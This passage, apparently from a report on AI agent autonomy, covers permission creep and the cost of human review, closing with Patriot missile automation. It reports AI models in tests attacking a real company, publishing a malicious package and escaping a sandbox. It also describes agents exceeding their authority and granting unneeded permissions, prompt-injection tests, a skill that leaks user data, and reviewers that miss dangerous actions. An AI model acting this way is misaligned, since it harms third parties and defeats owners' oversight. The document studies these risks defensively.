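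Anthropic's first report, in July, treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In September, Anthropic said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from Claude's statements. It had since rerun parts of the sessions with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

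Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that they had goals of their own. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even in a scenario designed to provoke it, 30% is still a high rate for such a harmful action.

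Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had broken out of their environment, whereas Claude had used a connection left open by mistake.

Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviors to its pre-release checks, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within its permitted scope. Its earlier checks had detected no sign of misalignment this severe, and the company says the most worrying behaviors are still difficult to find before release.

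## Unused capability and the pressure to lift restrictions

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much independence people give Claude Code, measured by the length of its turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

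Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose too, from 5% to 9% of turns. Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect Claude Code's settings, which then required approval by default, so new users had to find out how to change them.

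Anthropic concluded that there was a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that the models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. Its main evidence was that Claude Code's turns lengthened steadily over time. If the models' abilities alone had determined how long it worked, turns should have become suddenly longer with each new release. The steady increase suggests that users were gradually letting the agent do things it could already do. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

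This evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and people don't all switch to a new model immediately, so a jump in ability could still produce a smooth curve. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, although the models had presumably not become less capable. Anthropic suggests this may have happened because the number of users doubled and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. But if changes in users and projects can shorten the longest turns, they may also have lengthened them earlier. Better models could also account for the staff figures, because they would succeed more often and need fewer interventions even if no autonomy had gone unused.

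### Task difficulty and running time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compared this estimate with its own measurements of Claude Code, in which the 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, so the agent is not necessarily using only a seventh of its potential.

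METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how such estimates are made. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. An agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. This "50% time horizon" measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, whereas a turn's length measures how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so a five-hour time horizon and a 43-minute turn could describe the same piece of work, with no unused capability.

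Few owners would leave an agent alone on a job it fails half the time. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, and failure harms nobody. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when someone judges their work as a whole.

### Newer data

Both capability and use have grown quickly since then. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

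In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

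Companies' records of their own work also show lower AI performance than benchmarks do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such records with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internally measured horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. An owner who used the extrapolations to decide how much to delegate would greatly overestimate the system's unused autonomy.

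People are nevertheless delegating larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) studied the use of OpenAI's Codex. From the start of 2026 through June, the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. In one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users inside OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point, while about two thirds of users outside the company never had more than one.

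*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent dataset of real coding sessions from open-source developers, shows much less change. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. Anthropic found that individuals interrupt more as they gain experience. Both findings can be true, because a steady supply of new users could keep the average flat.

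### Withheld or merely unused

Johnston and colleagues point out that if capability alone determined adoption, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. Restrictions explain only part of why it differs. OpenAI's employees have no limits on how much AI they use, know the models well and share what they learn. Another company may have permission to use an agent for a job but no good way to check the result. Johnston and colleagues compare this with the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor, and the larger gains came only after they rearranged the factory floor around small motors.

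In the notation used earlier, C is what a system could do and A is what its principal permits. Let U be the part of its permitted work that it actually does. Then

C \ U = (C \ A) ∪ ((C ∩ A) \ U)

unused capability = withheld capability + permitted but unused capability

Lifting a restriction frees only the capability it withheld, not capability that goes unused for other reasons. Anthropic's overhang includes both kinds, and turn length doesn't show how much there is of each. Claude's reasons for stopping to consult the user give a hint. It requested missing credentials or access in 12% of stops and sought approval in 11%, but the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and an agent with broader permissions would still lack information about which approach the user prefers.

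### Where the pressure comes from

Waiting for approval visibly slows work. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's first announcement of the feature, acknowledged that a user who must approve every file change and shell command can't start a large task and walk away. Some users respond by turning off the checks. Anthropic later found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing the checks out of permission fatigue.

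Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The teams that adopted it may already have been the busiest, and a count of code changes doesn't measure their value. Managers can still use the figure in a budget, though they can seldom put a number on the accidents that were prevented.

Burdensome supervision can also weaken a check that remains in place. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand.

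A record without accidents makes the same checks look unnecessary. Anthropic attributes the gradual growth in automatic approval to trust that users build up over many sessions. Such a record is real evidence, but it is easy to overestimate. Suppose that each action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious loss, and that an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. The chance of ten days without a serious loss is

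(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 37%,

so more than a third of owners with an agent this dangerous would have nothing to report after ten days. The record also applies only to the conditions in which the agent earned it. Summer Yue's email agent had worked well for weeks, but on a small inbox.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of an organization that drew the wrong lesson from its successes. It examines the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. On earlier flights, hot gas had unexpectedly damaged the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Each time, engineers and managers analyzed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Nobody had to knowingly break a rule, because the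 standard for acceptable damage had shifted. NASA's engineers at least examined the seals, whereas a developer who approves a risky command without reading it, and loses nothing, doesn't know there was anything to examine.

Competition adds to the pressure. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, attributes several industrial disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, to organizations that moved gradually toward an accident while trying to cut costs in a competitive environment. Chernobyl was a Soviet state plant, so this can happen without commercial rivalry. There is less direct evidence about AI agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who faced heavier supervision demands and more problems with their agents also reported more pressure to keep up, but this association doesn't show that competition leads anyone to loosen restrictions.

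Competition can also reward safety when customers can compare how safe products are. Anthropic advertised auto mode with a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

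Requiring a person to approve each step makes some work impossible, rather than just delaying it. At the 99th percentile, OpenAI employees ran about 71 hours of agent turns a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. A person who spent 20 seconds on each action without pausing could review 1,440 actions in an eight-hour day. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, when there may be nobody at a desk to answer a prompt. On Anthropic's API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, partly because step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In war, people have much less time to make a decision.

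Finally, owners rarely see the harm that a restriction prevents. Anthropic described three internal cases in which auto mode stopped an action that might have been harmful. One was the attempt, described earlier, to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods. In another, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic knows about these cases because its software recorded the refusals. When a missing credential or a closed network connection blocks an action, the owner may see only an error message that looks like a nuisance.

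Even when refusals are recorded, the owner has to guess how much harm they prevented. Auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the reviewer has a real effect. But some of those refusals were probably mistakes, and some of the refused actions would have done no damage.

### Drift toward the safety limit

Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, explained how ordinary pressures of this kind add up. People have some freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations. Managers favor the ones that save money, and workers favor the ones that save effort. These variations can go only so far before the business fails, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. People think about money and effort every day, so they steer away from business failure and overwork and toward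 the safety limit, which they usually can't see. In a software team, a manager who wants more finished work and a developer who wants fewer permission prompts both push toward that limit.

Several layers of protection can hide the drift, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others still work. For example, one engineer might open the sandbox's network connection, knowing that a model reviews every upload. Another engineer, who believes the sandbox still blocks outside connections, might exempt uploads from review to save time. Each decision is sensible given what the engineer believes, but together they leave nothing to stop an upload.

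Rasmussen traced a similar pattern in the 1987 Zeebrugge disaster, in which a ferry capsized shortly after leaving harbor. Different parts of the company and the ports had made decisions about loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to work efficiently, and nobody could see the combined risk.

This theory relies heavily on accident investigations, which leave out organizations that resisted the same pressures. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in computer simulations under various scenarios. The simulations show that the pressures are enough to cause drift in principle, but not how often real organizations give in to them.

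Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would help for long, since people adapt to it and use it up. Safety campaigns work only while they continue. Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to identify the limits of safe operation, make them visible, and let people learn to work near them. An owner of AI agents could do this by occasionally showing reviewers harmless imitations of dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its hired testers, and telling them how many they approved.

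### What review costs and saves

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, and a person paid $60 an hour spends 20 seconds reviewing each one:

cost of review = 1,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours ≈ $333 a day

Suppose also that each action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a loss, and that the average loss is $5,000. Without review,

expected loss = 1,000 × 0.0001 × $5,000 = $500 a day.

The value of review is the share of this loss it prevents. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%, so the table uses those rates.

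| Average loss | Expected loss a day | Saved by catching 13.6% | Saved by catching 89% | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $500 | $68 | $445 | $333 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $680 | $4,450 | $333 |

If the average loss is $5,000, reviewers like Anthropic's testers cost about five times as much as they save, while a reviewer who caught 89% would save $112 a day more than they cost. If the average loss is $50,000, both are worth paying for. Reviewers break even at an average loss of about $24,500 at the lower catch rate and $3,700 at the higher one.

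In Anthropic's experiment, however, the 89% catch rate was for auto mode, which uses a little extra computing and no human time. No person was shown to match that rate. The owner may therefore be deciding whether to pay a person to review the same actions as well. As Willison pointed out, auto mode still misses 11% of dangerous commands, which in this example leaves an expected loss of about $55 a day. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At that rate, their review would save another $3 a day, or $28 if the average loss were $50,000, and both amounts are far less than $333.

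Reviewing fewer actions more carefully could still be worthwhile. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as on Anthropic's programming interface, there are eight a day, and spending five minutes on each costs $40. If those eight account for half of the loss that auto mode fails to prevent, and the average loss is $50,000, that half comes to about $275 a day, and the review saves money if it prevents more than about 15% of that amount. With an average loss of $5,000, the review would cost more than it could save, because only about $27 a day is at stake.

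The owner may not know which average is right. Suppose that 99 losses out of 100 cost $5,000 and the remaining one costs about $4.5 million:

0.99 × $5,000 + 0.01 × $4,505,000 = $50,000

The large loss happens about once in 1,000 days, so the owner has a 78% chance of not seeing one in a year of 250 working days. The accounts would then show an average loss of $5,000, and a person's review would look like a waste of money, even though it was worth twice its cost to an owner with no automated reviewer. A vendor with 1,000 such customers would see a large loss about once a day, so vendors can estimate these losses much better than any single owner can.

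The calculation counts only losses to the owner. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a test, the 15 systems that installed it belonged to other people. An owner who compares only their own costs and savings will therefore review too little. The calculation also leaves out the time an agent spends waiting and the useful work that reviewers refuse by mistake, both of which are reasons to review less.

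### Whether the unused autonomy should be used

The case for lifting a restriction is strongest when it is burdensome but prevents little harm, as when tired people routinely approve an AI system's actions. Lifting restrictions could do more than save programmers time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and argues that automated research could help people control AI systems and defend critical infrastructure.

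Excessive restrictions can also make a system less safe. Rasmussen argued that working close to a known limit may be safer than requiring a large margin, because a large margin is likely to erode unpredictably under pressure. For example, many users who found Claude Code's approval prompts too frequent turned off every check at once. Auto mode removes the requirement to ask, but it also restricts the agent by suspending users' broadest allow rules while it runs.

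The objection to "overhang" is that it makes any unused autonomy sound like a surplus that somebody ought to use. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, airline clerks were able to print a flight's passenger list, but the airline had good reason not to let them. It would be odd to call that unused ability an overhang. Anthropic defines the term factually, as models being able to handle more autonomy than they exercise. This is a reason to lift restrictions only if "handle" means more than finishing the task.

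A time horizon measures only whether the agent finishes. In AuthorizationBench, agents exceeded their authority about as often in runs that completed the task as in runs overall, so a model could double its time horizon without getting any better at staying within its limits. Time horizons also don't measure how good the finished work is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. *SWE-chat* found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code when developers left the writing entirely to the agent, compared with 0.15 when they shared it and 0.12 when they wrote the code themselves. Developers may leave the writing to an agent on projects where security matters less, which could explain part of the difference.

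Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy. This is too broad as a general rule, since an agent with only harmless tools can run unattended without endangering anyone. The argument is more persuasive for agents whose actions are hard to reverse or affect people who never agreed to the risk. OpenAI takes a similar position on its own research, saying that the benefits of automated research don't establish that it should pursue rapid self-improvement by AI systems, and that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices.

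Developers who use agents usually want the amount of autonomy to depend on the action and the safeguards around it. *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents whose autonomy can vary during a task, draws on a survey in which developers wanted strict oversight of some files and actions and much lighter oversight of others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked what would lead developers to grant more autonomy. Reliability came up in 66% of the answers, and firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects came up in 59%. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access, change, delete or release, and then let it work without supervising every action.

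## How software agents accumulate permissions

An agent's access tends to grow one problem at a time. A task fails because the agent lacks a permission, somebody grants a broad one so the work can continue, and the grant remains after the task ends. In a common version described by Microsoft, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than the fixes require because that is quicker than redesigning the role. Teams also make an agent an owner or administrator to get a trial working, and never reduce its permissions afterward.

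Removing a permission might break something, while leaving it in place causes no visible trouble. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), an executive at the security company Illumio says that organizations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

### From reading logs to changing production

Suppose an online shop sets up an agent to summarize the errors its servers record overnight. One engineer looks after the agent and gives it new jobs over the next few months.

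| Job | What the engineer does | What the job needs | The agent's access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarize errors | Assigns the standard reader role | Read logs | Read logs and customer records |
| 2. File a ticket for each error | Connects the ticket system | Read logs, write tickets | Read logs and customer records; write tickets |
| 3. Propose code fixes | Signs the agent in with the engineer's own code account | Read logs, change code | Read logs and customer records; write tickets; change and approve code |
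| 4. Restart a stuck test server | Grants a contributor role after the agent's first attempt fails | Read logs, restart test servers | Read logs and customer records; write tickets; change and approve code; restart test servers; change production servers |
| 5. Summarize errors again | Nothing | Read logs | The same as after job 4 |

The contributor role covers the shop's whole cloud account, including the production servers that customers use. The engineer only wanted the agent to restart a test server, and nobody at the shop decided that the agent should be able to change production.

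Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure this kind of growth. Let X_t be the agent's access during job t and N_t the access that the job needs. The total exposure is the number of unneeded permissions, added up over all the jobs:

Σ |X_t \ N_t| = 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 16

The method also separates leftover permissions, which some earlier job needed, from permissions that no job ever needed. By job 5, the shop's agent has three leftover permissions: writing tickets, changing code and restarting test servers. It never needed to read customer records, approve code or change production servers. If the engineer had removed only the leftover permissions, the agent could still have changed production servers. To prevent that, the engineer would have had to grant a narrower role at the start.

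Yu and colleagues applied the measure to 12 scripted workflows of four to seven steps. Average exposure was 26 when the agent received every permission at the start and 13 when it received each one only at first need. Permissions left in place after they were no longer needed accounted for 13 in both cases. These figures follow from how the researchers built the workflows. In a separate trial, a small model handled simulated email, and a planted message contained a request to send a second email to an outsider after the model had finished its legitimate sending. The model sent the second email in all nine runs in which it still had permission to send, and in none of the three in which the permission had expired.

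### Borrowed accounts and added tools

When the shop's agent signed in with the engineer's code account, it gained the power to approve code, though no one had granted it that permission. An agent on an employee's account can do whatever the employee can, including anything allowed by permissions left over from previous jobs. If the employee later gains more access, so does the agent. Microsoft warns that this arrangement can stall an investigation, because the logs may record which tool the agent used but not who authorized the action or under which role. If several agents share one credential, cutting off just one of them is slow.

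Together, new tools can also let an agent do things that no one approved. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticket system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk by itself. The shop's agent could copy customer records into a ticket that outside contractors can read, but only because it has both the reader role and access to the ticket system.

Many owners now extend their agents with skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a job. A skill may come from a stranger, and it runs with access the agent already has. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work", which records a user's periods of concentrated work and charts them. To produce last week's chart, the agent only needs to read local records, but the skill also tells it to send the report to somebody on the messaging service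 Telegram, and to collect and send out network settings and the user's command history.

The SkillScope program looks for actions of this kind. It maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code, and marks those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates plausible user requests and runs the skill with the suspicious action removed. An action counts as over-privileged if the request didn't authorize it or if the task succeeds without it. Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces, 68,312 of them usable and distinct. The program found suspicious actions in 8,328 and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the usable skills. Some of these skills are malicious, and others are carelessly written.

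"Confirmed" here means that the program's own test succeeded, and the true number may be a good deal lower. On 200 skills that people had labeled, half of them over-privileged, SkillScope scored 94.53% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms (the F1 score). That score corresponds to finding 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagging six of the 100 harmless ones. If the same rates held across the marketplaces, where harmless skills are far more common, and T were the true number of over-privileged skills, then

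0.95 × T + 0.06 × (68,312 − T) = 6,590, so T ≈ 2,800.

About 3,900 of the 6,590 confirmed cases would then be false alarms. This calculation can't replace the published figure, because six errors in 100 is an imprecise estimate and the labeled harmless skills may have been harder to judge than most. But even 2,800 skills would be about 4% of the total, and a user who installs several skills would have a fair chance of getting one of them.

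### Agents that accept permission requests

In the cases so far, a person granted the access or installed the skill. Agents that operate a phone can also grant permissions themselves, by tapping "Allow" when an app requests access. Suppose a user asks for a morning alarm, and the Clock app requests microphone access so that the user can stop alarms by voice. Setting an alarm doesn't require microphone access, but if the agent taps "Allow", the app keeps that access until somebody revokes it, and the user may never learn of it.

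*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four models respond to permission requests, using 67 tasks in five Android apps. The researchers inserted one request at the third step of each task. They ran each task four times per model, once with a request for a permission the task needed and three times with requests for permissions it didn't, for a total of 1,072 trials. They then repeated the test with a prompt that reminded the model to ask whether the current task requires the permission.

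| Model | Needed requests granted | Unneeded requests granted | Needed, with reminder | Unneeded, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 18.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 68.2% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 34.9% | 2.6% |

The reminder worked well for Gemini and Qwen, which had granted the most. For GPT-5, it also halved the share of needed permissions granted. A stricter prompt that required four steps before answering cut unneeded grants to 1.5% or less for every model, but the models then granted only 16% to 53% of the permissions they needed.

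The agents also judged the same request differently depending on their current task. In one test, the Calendar app asked for the user's contacts in order to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. Agents granted the request in 6 of 41 trials while playing music and in 43 of 56 while working in Calendar. They seem to approve requests that look like part of the current task without checking the stated reason.

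The researchers wrote the requests and made three quarters of them unnecessary, so the results don't show how often phone agents give away access in normal use. The models they tested are also no longer the newest. This form of creep is worrying because the grants can build up over many tasks without any person seeing a request.

### Saved approvals in Claude Code

Coding agents accumulate permissions largely through their users' settings. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, this saves an allow rule that applies to every future session in the same project, whereas permission to edit files ends with the session. Approving a command made of several parts this way can save up to five rules. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow, but a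 user in a hurry may not read the prompt.

Users can also write rules by hand, and small differences in wording matter a lot. A rule for "git log *" lets the agent view a project's history, while one for "git *" lets it do anything the version-control program Git can do, including a force-push.

Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. An interpreter rule is broader than it looks, because the agent can write a Python script that deletes files or contacts a server and then run it without asking. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed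 everything, and in the second, about 24% of all users had.

The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Rules stay until somebody deletes them, so the share could have grown even if users were not becoming more permissive, as long as more people wrote their first rule than deleted all of theirs.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A few heavy users could account for much of the 25% of interactive sessions that start with the checks bypassed. Users who bypass the checks inside an isolated container risk much less than those who bypass them on a machine that holds company data.

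These settings may not reflect what users want. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 22.4% refused blanket permission for anything. Yet an interpreter rule lets an agent open any file its user can open, unless a sandbox prevents it. The survey and the settings data cover different people, so nobody knows how many users have granted something they say they never would. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired of being asked.

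### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic first released auto mode as an optional research preview for customers on its Team plan. On August 14, 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. According to Claude Code's current documentation, terminal and code-editor sessions start in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider, except in organizations set up to comply with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Automated runs with no user present still start in manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the owner has approved it in advance.

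Anthropic gave two main reasons. One was that auto mode lets agents work for hours without interruption. The other was safety, for which it relied mostly on the experiment with hired testers and the comparison of flagged sessions. It also cited a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded by giving the reviewing model more information about the project it was protecting, and the share of attacks that the model missed fell from 12% to 7%. No people reviewed the same attacks, so the test doesn't show whether the model is better than a person.

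For someone who used to approve each command, the new default widens the agent's authority, however good the reviewer is, because the agent no longer needs that user's consent for most commands. But if the user approved almost everything anyway, the old requirement prevented little, and the reviewer will probably stop more of the dangerous commands.

For someone with an interpreter rule, auto mode is stricter than manual mode because it suspends such rules. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. People who bypass all checks have the most to gain from auto mode, but a new default may not change their mode, because Claude Code keeps a starting mode that the user has saved. On some plans, it shows a one-time prompt offering to change it.

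The new check catches some kinds of mistakes better than others. Auto mode caught most of the obviously dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. But in tests by Yang and colleagues, where the requests didn't state the limits, it blocked 11 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope (46%) and 19 of 52 actions within it (37%), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The reviewer was also inconsistent: it missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions during the original tasks, but when the researchers resubmitted the same actions, it missed 10 one time and 16 another.

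Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, though Claude still asks if the user's instructions depend on it. This could undo some of the benefit, because the agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that naming the target directly is a simple precaution. Claude Code never proposed an out-of-scope action when the user did this, but it did so for 38% of requests that gave only a range of tickets.

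### What companies report

Several surveys in 2026 asked companies whether their agents have too much access or exceed the access they have. Companies that sell products for controlling agents paid for three of them. Aembit funded the survey in the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), and Zenity funded the one in the alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Both sponsors helped write the questions. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates carried out for Cequence Security.

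| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary; 31% let agents run under employees' identities; 43% used shared service accounts |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions; 8% said agents never did |
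| Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees | 65% said an agent had acted out of scope; 33% gave agents only the access they need |

The headline figures sound more alarming than the answers behind them. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) explains that the 53% of respondents said agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes". Zenity's chief executive called violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently by counting everyone who didn't answer "never", which may include people who didn't know.

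The 65% in the Cequence survey combines the 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organization with the roughly 36% who reported a near miss that somebody caught in time. TechInformed reports the wording as acting outside "intended scope or authorized access", which could cover anything from an unwanted email to a serious breach. Cloud Security Alliance gives a mild example of a violation, in which a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers emails one of them to ask for a quote.

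The answers about how companies set up access are probably more reliable, since an IT manager can look up which accounts the agents use. In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only a third limited agents to what their jobs require. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* also reports that companies had paused or abandoned about 31% of their agent trials, and that many of those agents still had working credentials. The online shop's agent had the same kind of leftover access after job 4, but these agents are no longer being used at all.

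None of these surveys measured how often agents overstep. AuthorizationBench counted oversteps in runs that researchers could inspect, whereas the surveys counted organizations where somebody remembered one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that agents overstep in one ordinary task out of 260. The chance that a company sees at least one overstep in 1,000 tasks is

1 − (1 − 1/260)^1,000 ≈ 98%.

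Even if oversteps are rare, almost every company that uses agents heavily has therefore probably had at least one. The share that reports one depends largely on how closely companies monitor their agents. In the Cequence survey, 46% of respondents could not easily produce a full record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days.

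## Authority and automation in military systems

Armed forces had to decide how much a machine may do without human approval long before offices did. Some air-defense weapons can detect, classify and fire at an object without help from their crews, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. Commanders restrict the use of this ability through orders and through the mode in which the crew operates the weapon.

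The US Army's Patriot system, which fires interceptor missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot tracks and classifies objects but does not fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Changing the mode changes whether Patriot fires when the crew does nothing, but not how well it can tell a missile from an aircraft.

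A commander's orders can be stricter than a weapon's operating mode. For example, a commander might forbid a battery (a unit with its own radar and launchers) to fire without permission but leave it in automatic mode. The weapon can then fire on its own but is not authorized to, so the crew has to notice each engagement and stop it in time. The same order is much easier to obey in semi-automatic mode, because the weapon waits for the crew's command before firing.

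### How crews came to rely on automatic mode

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot missile system on and off for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile-defense system of the 1970s. Once a person gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer controlled the battle. That made sense for a weapon meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use, where misidentification is far more likely. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

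When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews first used that mode in combat against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because people could not work through each step of such an engagement fast enough. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. The Army came away confident in the automatic mode, and afterward it trained crews less and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the Army to be more cautious.

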